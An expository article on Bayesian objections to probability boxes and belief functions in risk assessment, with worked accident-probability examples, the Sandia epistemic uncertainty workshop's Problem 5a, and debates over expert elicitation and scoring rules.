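# Bayesian objections to probability boxes and belief functions in risk assessment

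## Probability boxes, belief functions and the Bayesian alternative

Probability boxes and belief functions let a risk analyst who cannot justify a single figure for the probability of an accident give a lower and an upper bound instead. They belong to a wider family called bounding methods. The main alternative is Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst uses one probability distribution, however thin the evidence, and revises it as data arrive. Bayesian statisticians have raised several objections to the bounds. The dispute matters in practice because a regulator given bounds may reach a different decision from one given a single figure.

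### What a risk assessment has to deliver

Safety standards treat risk as a combination of the severity of a harm and its likelihood. For a harm of given severity, the assessment therefore has to produce a probability to compare with a tolerance limit, which is the largest probability or frequency of that harm that a rule or policy accepts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such limits for reactors. The draft guidance discussed in NRC (1997) set a baseline guideline for reactor core damage of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one event in 10,000 years of operation. The operator of a plant above that figure could propose only changes that did not increase the risk. Not every field has such a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one AI developer's framework and recommended that the company state the largest risk it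 would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

The harms with the strictest limits are also the rarest, so there is little direct experience of them. Suppose the limit on the yearly probability of an accident is 10⁻⁴, and plants of a certain type have run for 1,000 plant-years without one. Even if the true probability were 10⁻³, ten times the limit, a clean record of that length would occur with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the true probability were 10⁻⁴, the probability of a clean record would fall to 5% only after about 30,000 plant-years. Analysts therefore turn to test results, engineering models and expert judgement, none of which determines a probability distribution by itself. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that for some risks from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of control, there are no relevant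 historical data at all.

### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, define aleatory uncertainty as the randomness that remains even under complete knowledge of a system, such as the differences in lifetime between components. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when data are few, models are doubtful or experts disagree. Further research can reduce epistemic uncertainty. It may also describe aleatory uncertainty better, but it cannot remove it. An accident assessment involves both kinds. If q is the yearly probability of an accident, the uncertainty about whether an accident happens this year is aleatory for a fixed q, and the uncertainty about the value of q is epistemic.

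The disagreement starts with how to calculate when knowledge is lacking. In *Verified computation with probabilities*, Ferson and Siegrist describe a question sent to Riskanal, a mailing list for risk analysts. If a quantity A lies between 2 and 4 and a quantity B between 3 and 5, what can one say about their sum? Half of those who replied gave each quantity a uniform distribution and obtained a triangular distribution from 5 to 9, which peaks at 7 and puts more than two-thirds of the probability between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half added the endpoints and answered only that the sum lies between 5 and 9. Ferson and Siegrist side with the interval. They argue that the peak at 7 comes from assumptions that the question does not contain, namely that all values within each range are equally probable and that A and B are independent. They concede that ordinary probability theory is sufficient wherever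 this kind of ignorance is negligible.

### The basic concepts

The cumulative distribution function of a quantity X gives, for every value x, the probability that X is no larger than x:

F(x) = P(X ≤ x)

A probability box, or p-box, consists of two such functions, a lower one L and an upper one U, between which the true distribution lies:

L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x

The gap between L and U expresses epistemic uncertainty, and the overall slant of the two curves expresses aleatory uncertainty. When L and U coincide, the p-box is an ordinary probability distribution. A p-box gives bounds both on the probability that X is below a given value and on the value of X at a given percentile. In an example from Ferson and Siegrist, the probability that X is below 10 is between 0 and 25%, and the 95th percentile of X is between 18.5 and 26.

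A mass function m resembles a probability distribution in that it assigns weights that sum to one. The weights, however, go to sets of possible values and not only to single values, and the sets may overlap. Two numbers then follow for any proposition A. Belief is the total mass of the sets that imply A, and plausibility is the total mass of the sets that are compatible with A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that lie wholly inside A

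Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that share at least one value with A

Belief never exceeds plausibility, and the plausibility of A is one minus the belief in its negation. The function Bel is called a belief function.

If the sets are intervals on the number line, a mass function yields a p-box directly. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, where the second term of the title means a mass function together with its sets, give the recipe. Let interval i run from aᵢ to bᵢ and carry mass mᵢ. Then

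U(x) = Σ mᵢ, over all intervals with aᵢ ≤ x

L(x) = Σ mᵢ, over all intervals with bᵢ ≤ x

Placing every mass at the lower end of its interval gives the cumulative distribution U, and placing every mass at the upper end gives L. U(x) is the plausibility that X is no larger than x, and L(x) is the belief that it is.

The most general of these concepts is the credal set, a set of probability distributions all of which the analyst regards as compatible with the evidence. Each member is a complete distribution that could serve in a standard decision analysis, as *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes clear; what the analyst lacks is a reason to pick one of them. For a credal set K, the lower and upper probability of an event A are the smallest and largest values that its members give:

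lower probability of A = min P(A), upper probability of A = max P(A), with P ranging over K

A p-box compactly describes the credal set of all distributions between L and U. Every belief function also describes a credal set, by giving its lower probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

### Three intervals for one accident probability

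Suppose an analyst must judge a plant against a tolerance limit of 10⁻⁴ per year. The analyst assigns a mass of 0.5 to the case in which the plant's good test results carry over to real operation, so that q lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The analyst assigns 0.3 to the case in which only a rougher engineering model holds, with q between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and the remaining 0.2 to the case in which neither is reliable and q could be anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². Within each interval, the analyst has no opinion about where q lies.

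Only the interval from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ lies wholly below the limit, so the belief that q complies is 0.5. All three intervals contain values below the limit, so the plausibility is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. Other limits give other pairs, and together these trace out the p-box for q:

| Limit on q | Belief that q complies, L | Plausibility that q complies, U |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 1 |
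| 10⁻³ | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 1 | 1 |

The expected value of q also has bounds. It is smallest when every mass is at the lower end of its interval, which gives 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. It is largest when every mass is at the upper end, which gives 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.3 × 10⁻³ + 0.2 × 10⁻² = 2.3 × 10⁻³. The upper bound is more than 600 times the lower bound, and the limit falls between them.

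Converting a mass function to a p-box loses information. Suppose the masses are instead 0.5 on [10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵], 0.2 on [10⁻⁶, 10⁻³], 0.1 on [10⁻⁵, 10⁻³] and 0.2 on [10⁻⁵, 10⁻²]. L and U are the same as before, but the belief that q lies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ drops from 0.3 to 0.1. Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying practical uncertainty representations*, point out that p-boxes suffice when the only question is whether a quantity crosses a threshold, so the loss is harmless when q is only compared with a limit.

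### What a Bayesian does with the same evidence

A Bayesian describes uncertainty about q with a prior, a single probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. One way to obtain a prior here is to keep the three masses and spread each over its interval. If each mass is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every factor of ten within an interval gets the same share, the probability that q complies with the limit is 0.75 and the expected value of q is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

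The expected value is the figure that counts for the coming year. Averaging over the possible values of q gives

P(accident this year) = ∫ q p(q) dq = E[q]

where p(q) is the density of the prior. For a Bayesian, then, the accident probability is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the plant fails, although the odds are three to one that q itself is below the limit. About three-quarters of the expected value comes from the widest interval, which holds only a fifth of the mass. The nuclear guideline has a similar logic, since NRC staff intended it for comparison with mean estimates.

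New data change the prior through Bayes' rule:

p(q | data) = p(data | q) p(q) / p(data)

The record of 1,000 plant-years without an accident has probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ for a given q. This is close to one for q = 10⁻⁵ and nearly zero for q = 10⁻², so the high values lose most of their weight. An analyst with a credal set can also apply Bayes' rule, updating each distribution in the set separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives this as the standard procedure. The results for two priors and for the whole credal set follow.

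| | Accident probability before the record | After 1,000 accident-free years |
|---|---|---|
| Prior with each mass even on a logarithmic scale | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Prior with each mass even on the ordinary scale | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bounds from all distributions that fit the masses | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the record included, the plant passes under the logarithmic prior and narrowly fails under the uniform prior, and the bounds still allow either result. The data narrow the bounds here, but in some problems the bounds widen whatever is observed, an effect called dilation. A Bayesian need not regard the two priors as equally good. For the widest interval, the uniform prior puts 90% of its mass above 10⁻³, which few engineers would accept on reflection. Beer, Ferson and Kreinovich (2012) favour bounds for many problems, but grant in *Imprecise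 Probabilities in Engineering Analyses* that the influence of the prior decays quickly as data accumulate. They are concerned with cases in which data are few and the prior dominates the result.

### The betting argument for a single probability

The classic argument for insisting on a single probability concerns bets and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if some proposition is true. A person's probability for the proposition is the price at which they would be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who prices a ticket on a proposition and a ticket on its negation at $0.51 each. Both tickets together cost $1.02 and exactly one of them will pay, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens, which is called a sure loss. Prices that violate the axioms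 of probability always allow a sure loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that prices that obey the axioms never allow one, at least for finite sets of bets.

The argument yields a single probability because it assumes that a person would buy and sell the ticket at the same price. Peter Walley, a statistician who developed the general theory of lower and upper probabilities, dropped that assumption. For Walley, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the same person would sell it. If a ticket pays $1 million if the plant has an accident this year, the Bayesian with the logarithmic prior would, before seeing the record, buy or sell it at about $280. The analyst with the three intervals would buy it at up to $3.70, sell it at $2,305 or more, and do neither at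 prices in between.

Anyone can avoid every sure loss by refusing to trade, so defenders of the betting argument have often turned to situations in which a person is forced to bet. A regulator who must either license a plant or refuse the licence is close to that situation.

### Origins, and the three objections

Belief functions go back to Arthur Dempster's 1967 paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. Dempster started from an ordinary probability distribution on one space and linked each point of that space to a set of points in another, which gives lower and upper probabilities on the second space. The paper also contains a rule for combining sources of information, now called Dempster's rule. In another paper, on random intervals on the number line, Dempster worked out the forerunner of the masses on intervals described above. Glenn Shafer developed the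 approach into a theory of evidence in 1976, and Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) became the standard work on lower and upper probabilities in general. P-boxes have a more computational background. Williamson and Downs introduced bounds on cumulative distribution functions in 1990, along with algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them, and Scott Ferson and colleagues gave these bounds their present name and promoted them in risk analysis. P-boxes remain uncommon. In a review that drew on some 370 publications, Kutej and Rass found that probabilistic methods still predominate in risk management, and they left p-boxes out of their main classification because it covers methods in common operational use.

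Bayesian critics make three objections to the bounding methods. First, they argue that the methods lack a coherent decision theory, so an analyst whose bounds lie on both sides of a tolerance limit has no sound way to reach a decision. Second, they argue that the bounds are wider than the evidence warrants because they leave out things the analyst knows, such as which values within a range are more probable. Third, they argue that the methods only postpone the choice of a prior, since someone still has to choose the endpoints and the masses. In the phrase Beer and colleagues use for this criticism of intervals, the demand for precise numbers is "just transferred to the bounds".

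## The Sandia test problem: one prior or bounds on every input

It is hard to settle whether bounds are too wide or priors assume too much while each side chooses its own examples. In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, which supplies technical evidence for decisions about the US nuclear stockpile, asked the different schools to work on the same problems. Martin Pilch of Sandia later added a safety requirement to one of the problems and analysed it in several ways. The result met the requirement comfortably in the Bayesian analysis but failed it in the analysis closest to bounding.

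### The workshop and its problems

The workshop took place in Albuquerque, New Mexico. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Epistemic Uncertainty Project*, the organisers wanted to bring together traditional probabilists, Bayesians, decision theorists and developers of newer theories of uncertainty, along with engineers who assess systems whose failure would have severe consequences. They invited 14 papers, selected seven more, and asked every author to solve at least some of the common problems.

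In *Challenge problems*, Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues (2004) describe two models, an algebraic formula and a differential equation. Both stand in for computer codes that can have hundreds of thousands of lines and take hours or days to run once. Oberkampf and his colleagues recommended no method and published no solutions, to keep the exchange open.

According to Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues (2004), in *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, some participants maintained that probability theory can handle every form of uncertainty, while most thought that lack of knowledge raises important issues of its own. They nevertheless agreed substantially about the answers. Anthony O'Hagan, Jeremy Oakley and Roger Cooke, who all defended probability, also objected to the way the organisers had posed the problems.

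### Problem 5a

The algebraic model is

y = (a + b)^a

where a and b are positive numbers with no stated physical meaning. (The double appearance of a causes trouble of its own for interval methods.) The logarithm of b follows a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation S. The variation of b is therefore aleatory, and the ignorance about a, M and S is epistemic. Three sources each give an interval for each of these three quantities. Pilch (2005), in *The Method of Belief Scales as a Means for Dealing with Uncertainty*, lists them as follows:

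| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| M | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.0 |
| S | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The workshop set no limit on y. Pilch treated values above 3 as unacceptable and, as a safety regulation might, required the probability of exceeding 3 to stay below 0.05.

If a, M and S had known values, nobody would disagree about the answer. The output exceeds 3 exactly when b exceeds 3^(1/a) − a, so

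P(y > 3) = 1 − Φ( [ln(3^(1/a) − a) − M] / S )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a = 1, for example, b has to exceed 2, and ln 2 is 0.693. With M = 1 and S = 0.1, that threshold lies about three standard deviations below the mean, and y almost always exceeds 3. Other values within the ranges give very different results:

| a | M | S | P(y > 3) |
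|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.999 |

The ranges alone thus allow almost any probability. Setting every input to its maximum does not give the worst case, because at a = 1 and M = 1 a smaller S makes a violation more probable.

### One requirement, five verdicts

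The simplest analyses use a single value for each input. Pilch obtained y = 1.54, well below 3, using values from the middle of the ranges. The result rose to 7.19 with a, M and S at their maxima and b at its 95th percentile.

For the Bayesian analysis, Pilch first judged the physically reasonable ranges to be 0.3 to 0.8 for a, 0.1 to 0.9 for M and 0.15 to 0.45 for S. Pilch assigned 90% of each input's probability to its range and the rest to the outer parts of the widest interval. Pilch also assumed that the inputs were independent, while noting that the problem offers no evidence for this. Averaging over M and S turned the many possible distributions of ln b into a single normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.41. This standard deviation is larger than the midrange value of S, 0.3, because it includes the uncertainty about M and S. In 10,000 random draws, y exceeded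 3 with a frequency of 0.0149, less than a third of the limit.

The next analysis kept the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Pilch drew 100 combinations of a, M and S from the same distributions and simulated the whole distribution of y for each, which gave 100 curves and a probability of exceeding 3 for each curve. In 68 of the simulations, y never exceeded 3. The 95th percentile of the probabilities was 0.048, and the highest was 0.3. An analyst could therefore state with 95% confidence, though only narrowly, that the true probability is below 0.05. Pilch concedes that 100 curves are probably too few to estimate a 95th percentile well.

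These two results are consistent. The figure of 0.0149 is essentially an average over the family of curves, much like the Bayesian's accident probability for the plant, and it can be below the limit even when a few curves are far above it. Whether those few curves matter depends on the requirement, and "less than 0.05" alone is not specific enough to settle it. Pilch cites two large assessments, one of US reactor safety and one of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste. Regulators judged compliance by mean values in both, and by that standard the Bayesian figure is the relevant one.

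The last analysis used Pilch's own method, which grades input values by credibility. A physically reasonable value gets a belief number of 1, an unreasonable value that nobody can rule out gets 0.1, and an incredible value gets 0.01 or less. These numbers are labels and need not sum to one, so they differ from belief as defined by a mass function. The analyst multiplies them across inputs, so two unreasonable values together count as incredible. The aim is to cover every credible combination, as an interval analysis does, without treating the extremes as being as credible as the rest.

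Pilch relabelled the same 100 curves with belief numbers instead of running new simulations. One curve with only reasonable inputs gave a probability of 0.0735 of exceeding 3. With one unreasonable input allowed, the highest probability was 0.3098, so the requirement failed in both cases.

| Analysis | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Midrange inputs | y = 1.54 | met |
| Extreme inputs | y = 7.19 | not met |
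| Bayesian | P(y > 3) = 0.0149 | met |
| Family of curves, with probabilities | 95th percentile of P(y > 3) = 0.048 | met |
| Family of curves, with belief numbers | largest P(y > 3) = 0.0735 or 0.3098 | not met |

The last two rows come from identical computer runs. In the second-to-last row, a high probability has little effect if few curves reach it, while in the last row a single credible curve is enough to fail the design.

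The two maxima in the last row are also too low to serve as bounds, because they are the largest values in a sample of 100. Pilch notes that random sampling is unlikely to hit the most extreme combinations. The formula above gives a maximum probability of 0.29 within the reasonable ranges, at a = 0.8, M = 0.9 and S = 0.45. If a alone may take the unreasonable value of 1, the maximum rises to 0.92, at M = 0.9 and S = 0.15.

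### How much the verdicts depend on judgement

Pilch's Bayesian analysis contains no observations, so the result depends entirely on the prior. If the 10% of the probability for a that lies outside the reasonable range is split evenly between the two ends, direct integration gives a result of about 0.015, in line with the simulation. More than half of that comes from values of a above 0.8, which hold only 5% of the weight. With the other inputs unchanged, the result reaches 0.05 once a little over a quarter of the weight lies above 0.8. A prior that is uniform over the widest interval for all three inputs gives about 0.045, which still passes.

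This is useful to a Bayesian because it reduces a dispute about three unknown quantities largely to the question of how probable it is that a exceeds 0.8. Someone who knew what a stood for might be able to answer that question.

The problem itself is of very little help with that answer, as a belief-function analysis shows. Ayyub (2002), in *From Dissecting Ignorance to Solving Algebraic Problems*, treated the sources in problems of this kind as equally credible and gave each interval the same mass. With three sources, each interval for a gets a mass of 1/3. Only the third source allows values above 0.8, so the weight there could be anything from 0 to 1/3. The Bayesian conclusion changes at a little over a quarter, which is within that range but would require most of the third source's mass to be at the top of its interval. Spreading that mass evenly puts only 7% above 0.8.

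If the masses for M and S are also 1/3 each, and the analyst multiplies them as if the inputs were independent, there are 27 combinations of intervals, each with a mass of 1/27. Each includes values of a at which a violation is practically impossible, so the plausibility that the design complies is 1. Only one combination guarantees compliance, namely the first source's interval for a with the second source's intervals for M and S, where the probability of exceeding 3 is at most 0.021, so the belief is 1/27, or about 0.04. Averaged over all 27 combinations, the probability that y exceeds 3 lies between practically 0 and 0.39. These bounds are narrower than the 0 to 0.999 from the widest ranges, but the limit of 0.05 still falls well inside them.

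Advocates of bounds did not all get the same bounds either. Ferson and Hajagos (2004), in *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers*, used p-boxes and got 1.05 to 3.79 for the mean of y. Gert de Cooman and Matthias Troffaes, who worked with Walley's kind of lower and upper probabilities, got 1.54 to 2.19. The formula and inputs were the same, so part of the width must come from the analysts' choices, such as how to combine three sources that disagree.

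The belief-number analysis is open to the same criticism. Pilch calls the choice of reasonable ranges arbitrary because the problem gives no physical evidence for them. Yet the verdict depends on them. If the reasonable range for *a* ended at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the highest probability with reasonable inputs would be 0.033 and the design would pass on that count. This supports the Bayesian complaint that bounding methods move the subjective choice elsewhere. But the choice is smaller, since the analyst has to say where a range ends without weighing the values within it.

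### A simpler formula, and a prior that depends on the units

Pilch's main charge against Bayesian methods is that they do not preserve information, meaning that the results can imply more than the inputs justify. To make the arithmetic transparent, Pilch illustrates the charge with another formula:

y = b^a, with a between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2

Nothing else is known about either input, so the output can be anything from 0 to 8. Suppose that values above 6 are dangerous.

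A common response, as in the Riskanal exchange, is to give both inputs uniform distributions. The usual justification is the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that adds the least information to what the analyst knows. When the analyst knows only a quantity's limits, that is the uniform distribution. A team from the UK's National Physical Laboratory gave every variable a uniform distribution in two cases of a benchmark exercise described by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation. The team was following the maximum-entropy rule in the standard guide to measurement uncertainty.

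With uniform distributions for a and b, Pilch obtained a probability of 0.0089 that y exceeds 6. That figure comes from simulation, and direct integration gives a slightly higher one. To exceed 6, b must be larger than 6^(1/a), which is possible only if a is above ln 6 / ln 2 = 2.585. Hence

P(y > 6) = ½ ∫ ½ (2 − 6^(1/a)) da, for a from 2.585 to 3

which is 0.010. Geometrically, the possible pairs of a and b form a rectangle, and the dangerous pairs lie in one corner of it that takes up 1% of the area. The small probability is simply the relative size of that corner.

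The size of the corner depends on how the analyst measures the inputs. Suppose b is the diameter of a pipe in centimetres. An engineer who knows only that the diameter is between 0 and 2 knows equally little about the cross-section, which is proportional to b² and for which b² lies between 0 and 4. Maximum entropy would now recommend a uniform distribution for b². The two distributions disagree, however. The first gives a diameter below 1 cm a probability of one half, and the second gives it one quarter. The probability of a dangerous output changes as well:

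| Quantities with a uniform distribution | P(y > 6) |
|---|---|
| 1/a and b | 0.004 |
| a and b | 0.010 |
| a and b² | 0.020 |
| a and b³ | 0.028 |

If the limit were 0.015, the design would pass if the engineer used the diameter and fail if the engineer used the cross-section, although the engineer knows the same thing in both cases. But the bounds are 0 and 1 whichever quantity the engineer uses, because a could be 1, and then y never exceeds 2, or a could be 3 and b could be 2, and then y is always 8.

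### Two readings of the small probability

Pilch argues that the figure of 0.0089 is logically inconsistent with the evidence, because the two ranges give no basis for calling some outputs more believable than others. Ferson and Siegrist made a similar objection to the triangular distribution. Later measurements could show that both inputs lie near their upper limits without contradicting anything known at the start. The probability of a dangerous output would then be far higher than 0.0089, though a decision maker might have taken that figure as cautious because uniform distributions are supposed to assume little. Pilch therefore warns that subjective distributions can give results that are not conservative. Bayesian updating would correct the error if enough data arrived, but for many of the systems that concern Sandia, a single peer-reviewed assessment takes so much effort that it may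 never be repeated.

A Bayesian can accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. The uniform distribution is a judgement about b and needs a defence like any other. If the engineer thinks that diameters near 2 cm are as probable as those near 1 cm, the distribution is right and the low probability follows from that belief. If not, the engineer should replace it. The table shows that no distribution is neutral for the diameter and the cross-section at once, which is a good reason to ask what is known about the pipe. On this view, Pilch has refuted an automatic rule for choosing priors, which many Bayesians never accepted.

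The Bayesian also objects that bounds of 0 and 1 are vacuous and leave a regulator who has to approve or reject the design knowing no more than before the analysis. The bounds are this wide because the admissible distributions include one that puts all its weight on a = 3 and b = 2, which hardly anyone would believe. Pilch recognises that strict intervals are often so wide that no affordable design can meet the requirement. Supporters of a rejected design then argue for narrower intervals, and critics answer that nobody can rule out the values this would exclude. The graded belief numbers are meant to resolve that argument, but they change nothing in the pipe example, because with only the two ranges as evidence, every value in them counts as reasonable.

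Defenders of bounds reply that vacuous results are correct when the inputs are this poor, and that a little more knowledge narrows them without a complete prior. An output above 6 requires b to be above 1.81, whatever the value of a. If the engineer judges that b exceeds 1.8 with a probability of at most 5%, the upper bound on the probability of a dangerous output falls from 1 to 0.05. This holds for every distribution of a and any dependence between a and b. The Bayesian needs full distributions for both inputs and an assumption about how they are related, while the engineer needs only a bound on one tail probability, though someone must still be able to give it.

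## Eliciting bounds from experts: is the choice of prior only postponed?

The 5% the engineer used to narrow the bounds for the pipe is itself a judgement. If the engineer had said 8%, the upper bound would have been 0.08, too high to show compliance with a limit of 0.05. Bayesian critics regard this as typical. They argue that an expert who cannot defend a probability of 0.3 will hardly find it easier to defend a range from 0.2 to 0.5, so the choice of bounds is still arbitrary. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether the expert, before being asked for a number, has in mind an exact probability that is hard to put into words or only a few rough comparisons.

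### An exact probability, imperfectly measured

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) take the first view in *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*. They hold that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and they attribute the imprecision of experts' statements to elicitation, the questioning by which an analyst turns an expert's knowledge into probabilities. They also argue that the information in the Sandia workshop's problems does not resemble what experts can realistically give.

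Much of the case for this view comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, measures uncertainty against an urn of N balls, of which R are red. A person adjusts R until drawing a red ball seems exactly as uncertain as the event being assessed, and the probability is then R/N. Lindley assumes only that people would want to do this if they knew how, not that they always can. People can believe that a probability exists without being able to measure it, just as they can with the distance to the moon.

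A defender of bounds can reject the comparison. The moon is at some exact distance whether or not anyone measures it, but a degree of belief may be no more exact than the comparisons a person is prepared to make. An expert may be sure that an accident is more probable than drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten and less probable than drawing the one red ball from an urn of four, but have no view about the urns in between.

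Lindley therefore also relies on arguments that show a cost to ignoring the rules of probability. One of them, from de Finetti, uses penalties. A person states a number x for an event and afterwards pays

S = (x − E)²

where E is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Penalties for different events add up. The plant with the three intervals provides an example. The belief that it complied with its limit was 0.5, and the belief that it did not was 0, because the plausibility of compliance was 1. Suppose an analyst states these two beliefs as estimates and pays the penalties:

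| Numbers stated for "complies" and "does not comply" | Penalty if the plant complies | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The second pair, which sums to one, has a lower penalty in both cases. Its numbers are also the ones that the logarithmic prior gave. Whenever stated numbers break the rules of probability, some set of numbers that follows them has a lower penalty whatever happens.

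In 1982 Lindley extended the result to a broad class of penalties. According to Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, the theorem assumes that each proposition gets one real number, that penalties add up, and that nobody should state numbers if other numbers would do at least as well in every case and better in some. It concludes only that a fixed formula can convert the stated numbers into probabilities. For example, if the penalty is the cube of the error instead of the square, a person whose probability is 0.2 does best by stating 1/3.

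The important assumption for the dispute about bounds is that each proposition gets one number. The table shows what is wrong with using belief as a single estimate of the truth, but an analyst who reports 0.5 and 1 as the lower and upper probability of compliance has not offered a single estimate. To rule out that report, a Bayesian must also assume that a rational person has exactly one number for every proposition, which Walley denies. Lindley calls probability the only satisfactory expression of uncertainty, but adds at once that this is "not strictly true" and recommends Walley's 1991 book as "a fine critique". Lindley's argument is disputed even for single numbers, since Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers replied in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* that some measures from fuzzy logic also pass the penalty test.

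### What the numbers have to mean

Roger Cooke, who ran a large programme of expert elicitation at the Delft University of Technology, objects to the alternatives on different grounds. In *The anatomy of the squizzel*, Cooke (2004) recalls asking Didier Dubois, a leading proponent of possibility theory, how many legs a squizzel has. Dubois answered, "First tell me what a squizzel is." Cooke feels the same way when someone asks for the degree of possibility that the Loch Ness monster exists. He objects that "degree of possibility" lacks an operational definition, a rule that connects a mathematical term with statements that people can understand and check without already knowing the term.

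Probability has such a definition, and Cooke prefers the statistician Leonard Savage's version of it. Suppose John can choose one of two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays $10,000 if the United States wins and $100 otherwise. If John picks the French ticket, his degree of belief in a French victory is at least as great as in an American one. If his choices among all such tickets satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability distribution represents them.

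Cooke gives two examples of what can go wrong without this kind of foundation. In the first, a reader gets an email from an unknown person called Quincy, and has a degree of belief of 1/2 that Quincy is a man and 1/2 that Quincy is a woman. Some fuzzy methods give "A and B" the smaller of the two degrees, so the degree of belief that Quincy is both is also 1/2. The second concerns possibility theory, for which Dubois and colleagues did work out a foundation in terms of choices. Suppose a person prefers $100 to a coin toss that wins or loses $1 million, and prefers $100 to $99. By the main axiom, the person should then prefer $100 to a coin toss that pays $1 million for heads and $99 for tails.

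Neither example counts against lower and upper probabilities. If the reader's bounds for "Quincy is a man" are 0.3 and 0.7, every distribution in the credal set still gives probability 0 to a combination the reader considers impossible, so both bounds for it are 0. In the other example, if the coin is known to be fair, the last bet has an expected value of about $500,000 under every distribution in the set, and nobody with such a set would prefer $100. Walley's buying and selling prices also give lower and upper probabilities an operational definition. Savage's set-up excludes them only because John has to take one of the tickets and every choice counts as a comparison of beliefs.

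Belief functions are more vulnerable to Cooke's criticism. If belief is just a lower probability, it has the same betting meaning. Shafer, however, meant it as a measure of the strength of evidence. A belief of 0.5 is comparable to the word of a witness who has a 50% chance of being reliable. An analyst can explain this to an expert, but it does not determine which bets to accept.

### What experts gave when asked

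Cooke also appeals to experience. By 2004 the Delft group and its partners had carried out more than 10,000 elicitations with 29 expert panels, on subjects from crane accidents and rocket propulsion to dikes and the eruption on Montserrat. In the Delft method, experts state percentiles of their distributions for the unknown quantities and for other quantities with which the analyst can check their performance. The analyst scores the experts on calibration (how well their stated probabilities agree with the outcomes) and on how informative their distributions are, then uses these scores to weight each expert in the combined distribution.

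According to Cooke, experts had no difficulty with subjective probability, though crane operators and others without formal education might need an intuitive explanation. Perhaps three experts objected to having their performance measured. Combining the experts' judgments with weights based on performance usually did better than weighting them equally or using the best single expert. None of the panels faced problems like the "bizarre" ones from the workshop, in which sources supply only intervals. When analysts report that experts cannot give distributions, Cooke suspects that the analysts' attitude is to blame.

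This is good evidence that elicitation can produce full distributions in practice, and the scoring is a reason to trust some of them. It is weaker evidence that the experts had exact probabilities in mind. Cooke remarks that experts generally cooperate and try to answer in the format the analyst suggests, so a panel asked for bounds might well have supplied bounds. The method also needs quantities on which to test the experts. Cooke says that suitable ones can always be found and that a field without any relevant measurements is outside the scope of expert judgement. That would exclude some of the questions for which analysts use bounds.

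### Equal probabilities on unequal knowledge

Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, reply directly to the claim that probability is perfect. They accept it where the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision, since that person's own beliefs then guide that person's own choice. In practice, experts usually write the assessment and someone else, such as a politician or a regulator, acts on it. The decision maker then receives a number without the knowledge behind it. Two assessments may give the same probability although one draws on reliable models and plentiful data and the other on strong assumptions over which experts disagree. In their notation,

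P(A | K₁) = P(A | K₂)

where K₁ and K₂ stand for very different bodies of background knowledge.

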